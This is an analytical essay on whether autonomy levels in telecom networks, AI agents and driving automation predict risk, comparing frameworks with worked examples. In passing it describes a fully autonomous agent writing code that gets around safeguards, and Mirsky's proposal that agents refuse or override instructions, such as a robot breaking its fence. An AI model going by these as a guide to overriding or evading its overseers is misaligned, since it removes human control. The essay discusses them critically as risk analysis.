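TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, an article about a 2025 workshop in Madrid, concludes that "the link between autonomy and measurable business outcomes remains fragile". The latest average levels were about 2.8 for radio networks, 2.5 for core networks and 2.4 for fault management in internet protocol networks. TM Forum called this encouraging but not enough to demonstrate "systemic change". Participants agreed that only evidence from real deployments, such as shorter repair times and better service availability, would build trust in Level 4.

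This admission is significant because TM Forum promotes the levels and has an incentive to present them favorably. It concerns business outcomes in general, which include repair time and availability, the outcomes that matter most for risk.

Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, raised two further problems at a TM Forum class on assessment. The first was that operators would inflate their grades if they assessed themselves, and Qian expected all of them to reach Level 4 by 2025 "unless there's external review". The second was that reaching Level 4 or 5 might be pointless if a capability cost too much or nobody wanted to use it. Qian suggested that assessments should also consider whether customers' experience had improved.

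### The harm a wrong change could do

None of these scoring methods accounts for the harm a wrong automated action could cause. Restarting one antenna and rerouting a whole country's traffic can receive the same score for execution.

Some of the frameworks contain safeguards. At Level 4, TM Forum's design for fault management still has people review high-risk commands. At every level, 3GPP gives human-reviewed decisions priority over the system's own. ETSI's index comes closest to grading harm, because a network can earn a 4 by deciding alone only in off-peak hours, when a mistake would usually affect fewer customers. But ETSI leaves the operator liable for errors and declares liability "out of scope" for determining the level.

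In *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2022), an ITU focus group proposed assessing safety separately. Whoever has the authority to let a network run itself can first have it evaluated for safety, robustness, accountability and other qualities, and can repeat the evaluation later. This is probably the right approach, but the evaluation is optional and doesn't affect the level, so a network could reach Level 4 without it.

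One defense of the scoring methods is that the levels exist to improve efficiency, not safety. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Levels Evaluation Whitepaper* (2024) says evaluation is meant to help operators find improvements and deploy autonomous networks faster, and notes a growing demand for comparisons with other operators. This defense seems fair, since a fuel economy rating doesn't need to include crash tests either. It doesn't work for operators that also present fewer major faults as a benefit of higher levels, because they are making a claim about risk and need evidence to support it.

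TM Forum already has a way to collect some of that evidence. Its blueprint includes a formula, separate from the levels, for major faults that network changes cause:

major faults from changes = (1 − share of major changes that succeed first time) × number of major changes

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 major changes a year, of which 98% succeed first time and the other 20 cause major faults. Automation raises the success rate to 99%, but it also makes changes so much easier that the operator now makes 5,000 a year. Each change is half as likely to go wrong, yet the network has 50 major faults a year instead of 20. The operator's level would have risen even though its customers experienced more major faults.

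## AI agent levels as a measure of danger

Telecom operators set targets for raising their autonomy levels, whereas many writers on AI agents want to limit how high an agent's level can go. They worry that agents act on their own output. If a chatbot writes malicious code, harm usually follows only when a person runs it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

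### Why less oversight could mean more harm

Each step that a person stops reviewing is one less chance to catch a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. If the miss rate is the share of mistakes the reviewer fails to catch (1 when nobody is reviewing), then:

chance of at least one uncaught mistake = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × miss rate)^steps

| Steps | Reviewer | Chance of an uncaught mistake |
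| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Catches 80% of mistakes | 4% |
| 20 | None | 18% |
| 200 | Catches 80% of mistakes | 33% |
| 200 | Catches 20% of mistakes | 80% |
| 200 | None | 87% |

Higher levels usually bring both less review and longer chains of action, so the two effects add up. The formula treats mistakes as independent, but they often aren't. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may build the next 50 steps on the error. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues warn of such cascading errors, and of steps that each look safe but together do harm. But an agent that checks its own work may fix some mistakes before they matter.

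The fourth row shows a problem with relying on the level to measure danger. Feng and colleagues worry that people who only approve an agent's actions will lose interest and approve them without checking. A reviewer who catches 20% of mistakes over 200 steps is barely better than no reviewer, but the agent still gets a lower level than one that runs without approval.

Responsibility can also become harder to assign. Many businesses build agents on another company's platform. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform company can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. If such an agent refunds the wrong customers, each company can plausibly blame the other. Users may not understand their own role either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give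 instructions because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their scale grades how much of a program the AI model controls:

1. *Simple processor.* The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. *Router.* The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
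3. *Tool call.* The model chooses a function to run and the inputs to give it.
4. *Multi-step agent.* The model also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. *Fully autonomous agent.* The model writes new code and runs it.

At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write code that nobody anticipated, including code that gets around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider this level especially dangerous.

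They also reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for nine, including safety, privacy and security. For the other five, such as efficiency and equity, more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. They found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy but many foreseeable harms.

One example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

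The argument about new code is good, but it concerns only one step of the scale and gives little reason to think that moving from a router to a tool call adds much danger. The verdicts on the 14 values are the researchers' own judgments, not measured rates of harm. The missile example strongly supports human checks before irreversible decisions, but it is less relevant to low-stakes tasks such as sorting holiday photos.

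Too little autonomy can also be dangerous. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares AI agents to guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to refuse an order to cross when a car is coming. Mirsky argues that agents should similarly check whether an instruction conflicts with a standing goal, such as keeping the user safe. If it does, they should propose an alternative or, if necessary, refuse.

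This is convincing for refusals, because a guide robot that wrongly refuses to cross usually only delays its user. But Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives during a fire. If that robot is wrong about the fire, it has carried explosives out of the warehouse unnecessarily.

### What the scales measure

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt SAE International's driving levels, as Mirsky does. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades ways for people and AI to work together on six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in a summary. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) proposes another six as a draft for discussion. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance,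 an industry association.

| Level | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky | Morris and colleagues | Reavis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Measures* | User's role | Tasks done without direction | Independence of decisions | AI's role | What people authorize |
| 0 | (none) | Acts only as told | Follows a fixed routine | No AI | AI informs, people act |
| 1 | Operator | One automated task | Supports a person's actions | Tool | Each action |
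| 2 | Collaborator | Several tasks, with a person ready to take over | Does defined sub-tasks alone | Consultant | A plan |
| 3 | Consultant | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Works alone in some conditions and can hand back control | Collaborator | Boundaries |
| 4 | Approver | All tasks in certain circumstances | Works alone under constraints, and people can override it | Expert | Broad operation, with monitoring |
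| 5 | Observer | All tasks without oversight | Works alone in all conditions | Agent | Self-set goals |

The two scales use some of the same words to mean different things. The "consultant" at Feng and colleagues' Level 3 is a person whom the agent asks for advice, while at Morris and colleagues' Level 2 the consultant is the AI, which helps only when a person calls on it.

The scales also define their top levels differently. At Feng and colleagues' Level 5, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. Morris and colleagues assume that an agent at their Level 5 knows when to consult people and acts in line with human intentions, so their definition includes some safety. Reavis reserves Level 5 for agents that can set their own goals. An agent that pursues a fixed goal with no user input would therefore be Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but only Level 4 on Reavis's.

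The level numbers also don't match those used for driving. A Level 4 car must handle fallback without relying on a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's Level 4 agent can work alone only in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in all others. In that respect, their Level 4 is closer to SAE International's Level 3.

None of the five scales directly measures capability, meaning how well an agent performs. Morris and colleagues come closest, because they say which capabilities make each autonomy level practical. But they write that progress in capability has "unlocked, but not determined" the level. For example, even when Level 5 cars are widely available, people might choose a Level 0 car for driving lessons or when bad weather stops the sensors from working.

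Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's effect on the world, which they call *efficacy*, separately from its autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* instead scores impact and oversight as attributes of autonomy. A score that includes impact should track risk better, but partly because impact is itself part of risk.

### One coding agent on four scales

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry rates Anthropic's command-line coding agent from Level 1 to Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, depending on its settings. In plan mode, Claude Code works much like a chatbot. By default, it can read files but needs permission to edit them or run commands. With automatic approval, it can take many steps alone, and the user can confine it to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach.

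The Index gives only the range on Feng and colleagues' scale. Applying each scale's definitions to the three settings gives roughly these levels:

| Setting | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky | Reavis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposes a plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks before each edit or command | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Works without approval in a sandbox | 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 |

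The scales rank the settings in broadly the same order, although Mirsky's doesn't separate the first two. The level numbers differ, however. For example, the third setting is Level 3 on Reavis's scale because the sandbox is a boundary. On Mirsky's it is Level 4, because it resembles a robot that works freely in a fenced warehouse while supervisors can override it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, the level depends on whether the agent's occasional questions count as relying on a person for critical decisions.

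A difference of one level can change who must approve the agent. Reavis suggests a formal review board for Level 3 and executive authorization for Level 4. A company that applied Reavis's rules to Feng and colleagues' level numbers would ask its executives to authorize the sandboxed agent when a review board's approval was enough.

On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, Claude Code appears to be at the top level even when a developer approves every command, because it writes and runs new code. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent in a secure sandbox. They probably intend this narrower definition, since they recommend keeping agents within set limits and the broader definition would mean they were arguing against a widely used programming tool.

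Claude Code isn't unusual in covering several levels. Staufer and colleagues graded 30 products on Feng and colleagues' scale:

| Type of product | Number | Typical levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistants | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs them, 3 to 5 once deployed |

HubSpot's Breeze agents operate at Levels 1 to 3 during design, but at Level 5 when an event such as a database change triggers them. To relate level to harm, researchers therefore need to know which mode an agent was in, just as crash researchers need to know which driving feature was on.

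The grades come from public information, not tests of how the agents behave. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. That is encouraging, but the reviewers checked existing grades instead of assigning their own, and most of the fields have nothing to do with autonomy.

The Index offers some indirect support for the view that higher levels are more dangerous. Public safety information was missing from 44% of the relevant fields for chat assistants, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business agents, so the types that can act most independently had the least safety documentation. But these figures measure documentation rather than harm, and Claude Code, which can reach Level 4, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

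### Experiments on automation and its failures

The best general evidence comes from research on how people work with automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It graded the degree of automation using the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which run from gathering information to carrying out an action. Automation ranked higher if it reached a later stage or did more within a stage.

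More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The effect doesn't settle whether more automation is riskier overall, because that depends on how often the automation fails. With invented error rates:

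| | Less automation | More automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors when automation works | 4% | 2% |
| Errors when automation fails | 20% | 50% |
| Overall errors if it fails 1% of the time | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Overall errors if it fails 10% of the time | 5.6% | 6.8% |

In this example, more automation is safer if it fails less than about 6% of the time, assuming all errors are equally bad. If errors during failures do more damage than other errors, the break-even point is lower.

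Onnasch and colleagues found that failures did the most harm when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Nearly all AI agents already choose actions, so the results may apply more to the difference between a chatbot and an agent than to the difference between a Level 3 and a Level 4 agent.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect under more realistic conditions, with expert operators performing control tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The predicted trade-off did not appear. In a separate response to a critic, they had already doubted that experimental data could predict performance in complex systems, which they consider "essentially unpredictable".

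In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Three of the reply's four authors had also worked on the 2014 analysis, so they weren't neutral, but their objection is reasonable. Experts are hard to recruit, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect. It is also possible that training protects experts from an effect that appears in simpler laboratory tasks.

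A later experiment supports part of the original finding. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had participants manage simulated air traffic with automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants who had been using less automation stepped in faster. This was again a simulation, and a faster response is only one part of performing well after a failure.

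More automation probably makes failures harder for people to handle in at least some settings. It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents. Most of their users don't have a plant operator's training, so the effect could be large. But a developer can often inspect or undo an agent's work afterwards, while an air traffic controller may have only seconds to respond.

### Autonomy as a design choice

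Feng and colleagues accept that autonomy brings serious risks, but they don't think a more capable agent has to be more autonomous. They describe an agent researching the economic impact of generative AI at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request, and change only the design of its interaction with the user. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. At Level 3 the agent plans the research but asks which topics to explore. At Level 5 it delivers a finished report without any input from the user.

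They also give an example in which two levels carry similar risk. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, and a Level 4 agent can do the same once a user clicks "approve". A safety test that leaves out the user would pass the Level 4 agent because it can't finish the task alone, even though in practice one careless click would let it do so.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for autonomy that doesn't fully separate it from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement each time the agent falls short of a target success rate. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needs to succeed. This works for a capable agent that waits for approval. But an incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though nobody was supervising it. The test could therefore give a reassuringly low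 level to an agent that does a lot of damage alone.

If autonomy is a choice, people can match it to the task. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises software engineers to use low autonomy when they want to limit risk and keep changes reversible, and to ask what level each task deserves and what checks would justify it.

Giving the more dangerous work to low-level agents is sensible, but it makes the relation between level and harm harder to study. Like cars that drive mostly in cities, these agents could have the worse record simply because their work is more dangerous. Companies may also give more autonomy to their most capable agents, which can do more damage when they go wrong. Some of the harm at high levels would then come from capability rather than autonomy. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks at several levels.

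### Levels as one part of a risk score

Newer risk schemes use the autonomy level as one input among several. Reavis writes that "autonomy alone doesn't determine risk" and that a Level 3 agent with narrow, well-enforced boundaries can be quite safe. The Cloud Security Alliance's risk assessment combines autonomy with how critical the system is, what it can access and how widely its effects could spread.

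The framework of Liu and colleagues, TrustX ARC, gives the level a limited role. Level 5 puts an agent in the high tier automatically, while Levels 3 and 4 can lift a borderline case from low to medium. Otherwise the tier comes from the twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues applied the framework to seven typical kinds of agent:

| Agent | Autonomy level | Highest dimension score | Risk tier |
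| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1 to 2 | 2 | Medium |
| Decision support | 1 to 2 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 2 | Medium |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 3 | High |
| Physical agent | 5 | 3 | High |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 3 | High |

Decision support systems only advise people, but they are in the high tier because some handle regulated data, such as medical records. Two of the seven agents are at Level 3 but in different tiers. None of the seven is in the low tier, although three are at Level 1 or 2.

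The level does not change any of these agents' tiers. Both Level 5 agents score 3 on several dimensions, including some unrelated to supervision, so they would be in the high tier anyway. The other five also get their tiers from their dimension scores. The level could still matter for an agent with low dimension scores, but these examples give no evidence that it adds information.

The dimension scores also have problems. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments, and in their rubric full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Yet they give their example a 1, the score for agents that can only read or advise. A 3 would have moved it from medium to high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may get different results.

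The framework's scores are illustrative and aren't accompanied by any record of harm, so they can't show whether the tiers predict incidents. A company using the framework could test this by recording each agent's level, dimension scores, number of actions and incidents, then checking whether its predictions of incidents got worse when it left out the level.

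## The objection that one number cannot carry the risk of a task

In the TrustX ARC examples, the dimension scores decided every agent's risk tier and the autonomy level decided none. Critics of autonomy levels would not be surprised. Their argument is older than AI agents and goes roughly like this:

1. Autonomy is several quantities, so a single number hides differences between systems.
2. The middle levels leave people with a job they do badly, which is watching a machine that rarely fails.
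3. Harm depends mostly on things the level leaves out: what the system may touch, whether anyone can undo its actions, how fast it acts and how long it runs unattended.
4. So the level can't show how risky a task is.

The objection's premises are mostly true. Its conclusion is right for comparisons between different tasks, but much weaker for comparisons of the same task at two levels.

### Four stages and three axes

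Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave each of the four stages of a task its own level of automation. They advised designers to choose each level mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The levels themselves therefore left out reliability and consequences from the start.

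*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes metrics for uncrewed vehicles in military, homeland security and manufacturing work. It has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. A robot that mows a fenced lawn by itself ranks higher on human independence than one that searches a collapsed building under an operator's control, but lower on the other two axes, so it is not obvious which robot is more autonomous.

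The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further and told the department in a briefing to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called levels unproductive. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists the "cognitive echelon" as one of the framework's three facets. The term means the scope of control, such as steering one aircraft or directing a whole mission.

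But a single number can leave out a great deal and still predict well. A house's floor area omits its location and condition, but larger houses usually cost more. If agents that act alone also tend to have broad access and difficult work, the autonomy level could predict harm without measuring access or difficulty. Whether the three go together is an empirical question that the frameworks don't answer.

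Adding axes also requires more data. Three axes with five grades each make 125 combinations. A company with 50 recorded incidents would have none for most of those combinations, whereas a single five-level scale would give it ten per level on average. More axes also don't necessarily bring a framework closer to measuring risk, since none of the three ALFUS axes measures how much harm a failure would do.

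### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the classic problem with supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not automate, usually including taking over when the automation fails. Failures are rare and often come at difficult moments, so operators have had little practice when they need the most skill. More reliable automation makes this worse because operators practice even less.

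Canellas and Haga apply the same reasoning to Level 2 driving, where the driver supervises a system that steers and controls speed. They call the driver's job "leftover allocation" and compare it to working with a teammate who is the only one with the instructions. If the teammate can't finish the assignment, you have to take over without warning, and any failure is your fault.

Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine for long periods. While monitoring, they also lose track of the situation and tend to accept the machine's judgment without looking for contrary evidence. Their workload is very low until something happens, then suddenly very high. A Level 2 driver must also decide when to use the system, often without knowing its limits.

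Walter Huang died in 2018 when a Tesla Model X crashed into a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga argue that such inattention is predictable from decades of research, so designers could foresee it and should not be legally able to put all the blame on the driver.

This is a strong argument about responsibility. It is less clear that it makes Level 2 the most dangerous level, because a system that makes its supervisor worse may also need supervision less often. Take three invented Level 2 systems:

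| | Basic | Slightly better | Much better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures per 100,000 miles | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Share the driver catches | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Uncaught failures per 100,000 miles | 50 | 100 | 4 |

The slightly better system is twice as dangerous as the basic one because drivers relax more than its reliability justifies. The much better system is by far the safest, even though its drivers are the least attentive. Drivers of the basic system miss 5% of failures, so inattention can make things at most 20 times worse, when drivers miss every failure. A system with less than a twentieth of the basic system's failures is therefore safer even if its driver misses all of them.

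All three systems are Level 2, which supports the critics' view that the number is not enough. But if Level 2 reliably gives drivers a job that people can't do, as their argument assumes, then knowing that a feature is Level 2 helps predict harm, which partly undermines their conclusion. Harm would then peak in the middle of the scale.

### Capability, permission and reversibility

An employee may be able to approve a large contract but still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, apply this distinction to the company's AI agents, grading what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent performs single tasks when called, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, and at A5 it makes operational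 decisions within the company's policies.

An agent's capability sets its maximum autonomy level. Reviewers then choose an allowed level by considering the possible impact, who is accountable and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the agent.

Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that the company already uses:

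| | Data repair agent | Oil field assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Finds and fills gaps in drilling data | Answers engineers' questions about wells and equipment |
| Capability | C4 | C3 |
| Allowed level | A3 | A2 |
| Can people check the output? | Yes, against known data | Not independently |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Usually | Often not, for example once equipment is down a well |

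The agent with the higher allowed level has the job where mistakes matter less, so it might well have the better safety record even though it acts more freely.

The data agent also shows that reversibility is a matter of degree. Zheng and colleagues count its repairs as reversible, but warn that an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data without anyone noticing. Although engineers can restore the data later, they can't take back a decision they have already based on the corrupted version.

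Zheng and colleagues say reversibility falls as the allowed autonomy level rises. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat the two separately, which seems better because reversibility depends on the action itself. Whether a manager must approve a payment depends on the agent's autonomy, but approval does not make the payment any easier to recover.

Safin and Balta, who work at the German research institute fortiss, take their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. They add five levels of *agency*, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect:

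| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Work with the material in front of it | Summarize a document |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Check a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources | Search a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a draft case note |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or make a payment |

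One of their examples is an agent that scans new laws all day and posts briefings for staff to read. It has high autonomy but, in their classification, only read access to outside sources. Another agent updates official records and sends formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. Judged by autonomy alone, the first looks more dangerous, although the second can do much more damage with one action. (Reading isn't harmless either. An agent that can open private files and search the web could leak a secret in a search query.)

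Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less agency, because fewer people are there to correct it. For example, an agent that only saves drafts can reasonably run with fewer checks than one that writes directly to the official record. They illustrate this trade-off with curves, which they describe as a sketch with no formal relationship behind it. So their advice is plausible, but they don't specify how much agency to remove for a given increase in autonomy.

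A defender of levels could accept all of this and reply that levels were never meant to cover permission, just as SAE International expects people to state a driving feature's operating conditions next to its level. That is a fair defense of the scale, but it means that anyone who wants to know the risk has to ask about permission separately.

### Speed and time unattended

Suppose an agent updates 600 customer records an hour and a bad instruction makes every update wrong. It can spoil up to 600 records before anyone notices if someone checks its work every hour, and up to 14,400 if someone checks once a day. The user only observes in both cases, so both are Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

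The amount of work an agent can do between checks is growing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. METR expresses part of this progress as a *time horizon*, measured in minutes or hours.

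Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains that METR's time horizon measures how long people take over software tasks that an AI completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean ten hours of unattended running. A model might finish a ten-hour task much faster than a person would, or spend a while on it and fail.

Equal jumps in the measure don't mean equal gains in ability. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found it much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Results also vary with the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

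A time horizon measures an agent's capability on certain tasks, but the owner still decides how long the agent runs without a check. The two are probably related, because people are more likely to leave an agent alone when it usually succeeds. An agent with a one-minute horizon soon gets stuck and has to return to its user, while one that can do a day's work may do more damage before it returns.

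### A calendar agent and a payment agent

At a hypothetical company, one agent arranges meetings without review. Another pays suppliers, and the company is deciding whether a person should approve each payment.

| | Calendar agent | Payment agent, no review | Payment agent, with review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions a month | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors a month | 100 | 1 | 1 |
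| Share of errors a person catches | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $100 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

With review, the payment agent is at a lower autonomy level than the calendar agent, acts less often and makes fewer mistakes per action, but it still loses 100 times as much money. The reviewer would have to catch 99.8% of its errors to bring its losses down to $100, which would be hard for someone who sees about one error in a thousand payments.

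Changes that don't affect the autonomy level can reduce the expected loss more than adding a reviewer does. If the bank can recover 90% of the money from mistaken payments, the expected loss without a reviewer is $5,000 a month, half of what it is with a reviewer and no recovery. If the company instead caps each payment at $500 and the agent still makes one error a month, the company loses at most $500 a month. With both the cap and the reviewer, the expected loss is at most $100 a month, no more than the calendar agent's.

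The company might not notice the danger for some time. The reviewed payment agent has about an 82% chance of making no uncaught error in a given month, so a one-month trial would probably look perfect. The calendar agent would look much worse because it would make about 100 visible mistakes in the same month.

The example favors the critics because one mistake costs 50,000 times as much as the other. If the mistakes were similarly costly, the difference in review could easily matter more than the difference in task. Lowering the payment agent's level is still worthwhile, because it cuts the expected loss by $40,000 a month. The level should therefore matter a lot to someone deciding how to run this agent, but someone using levels to decide which of the company's agents to worry about would pick the wrong one.

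### Ratings that start from the harm

Car engineers already have a rating that starts from possible harm instead of from who does the work. It is the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, in ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine a particular malfunction in a particular driving situation, and grade it on three scales:

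- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and grades how likely the car is to be in that situation. This is narrower than exposure in the sense of total use.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and grades how easily the driver, or someone else nearby, could avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of drivers could.

If no grade is zero, adding the three digits gives the rating. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the most demanding, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

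Two features at the same SAE level can get very different ratings. With illustrative grades for two Level 2 features:

| | Highway assistance | Parking assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | Sudden sharp steering at 110 km/h | Sudden sharp steering at 5 km/h |
| Severity | S3 | S1 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C3 | C2 |
| Rating | D | A |

The SAE level and the ASIL describe different things. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a guide to SAE International's terms, a developer who states a feature's level and operating conditions is making a promise to the public about what the feature can do. An ASIL depends on what would happen if part of the feature broke.

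The driver's role affects only one of the three grades that determine the ASIL, controllability. Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane on a motorway. An attentive driver can easily correct this, so an engineer might grade it S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. If the maker tells drivers they may stop watching, the same fault becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL D. If Canellas and Haga are right about supervision, an engineer who assumes that every Level 2 driver is attentive will set the controllability grade too low.

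ASILs specify how carefully engineers must develop a part. They don't measure how dangerous the finished part is, and a well-made part with a D rating may be among the most reliable in the car. They also don't cover a system that works as designed but fails to recognize a pedestrian, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448.

A single rating can reflect risk if severity is one of its inputs, as it is for an ASIL. Autonomy levels usually describe only who does what, so critics who object to using one number seem to misdescribe the problem slightly.

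### Koopman's operating modes

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would replace the SAE levels when people talk to consumers and legislators. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, is explicit that the proposal is "not a replacement" for the levels in engineering. It has five modes and no numbers:

| Mode | The person's role | Who ensures safe driving | Who handles other safety | Rough SAE level |
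| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Drives | Person | Person | 1 and parts of 2 |
| Supervised | Watches the road and takes over | Person | Person | 2 and 3 |
| Automated | May ignore the road | Vehicle | Person | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomous | No driver needed | Vehicle | Vehicle | 4 and 5, with extra duties |
| Road testing | Trained safety driver | Person | Person | None |

"Other safety" includes buckling up children, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. The SAE levels don't cover any of this, so even a Level 5 car might not be safe to send out with only small children inside.

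Dropping the numbers avoids implying that a higher level is better. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, which introduces Koopman's guide, warns that higher SAE levels don't necessarily mean more safety. The road testing mode also puts prototypes with a test driver in a separate category, whereas SAE International assigns them a level based on what their maker intends them to do.

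Koopman builds some safety requirements into the modes. A supervised car must have an effective system for monitoring its driver. Ordinary drivers should supervise only tasks like motorway cruising, because a car that turns at intersections is too hard for them to supervise safely. SAE International sets no such limit on Level 2.

The most debatable choice is to put SAE Level 3, at which the driver may stop watching the road, under "supervised". Koopman points out that the driver may still have to notice a problem and take over without warning, and that some companies use "Level 3" for cars that can stop safely even if the driver notices nothing. This is a good reason not to tell the public only that a car is "Level 3".

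The modes have much the same weakness as the levels when used as a guide to risk. A delivery robot at walking pace and a heavy truck at motorway speed can both be autonomous. The ability to stop safely also varies. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which the risk of a stop depends on where the vehicle stops, how often it has to stop and how long it stays there. A truck that pulls onto the shoulder once a year could be in the same mode as one that blocks a lane every week.

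Warg and colleagues also describe an even simpler scheme from the software company Zenseact, which only distinguishes supervised features from unsupervised ones. As of 2023, none of the alternatives had become as widely accepted as the SAE levels.

### The case for keeping a simple scale

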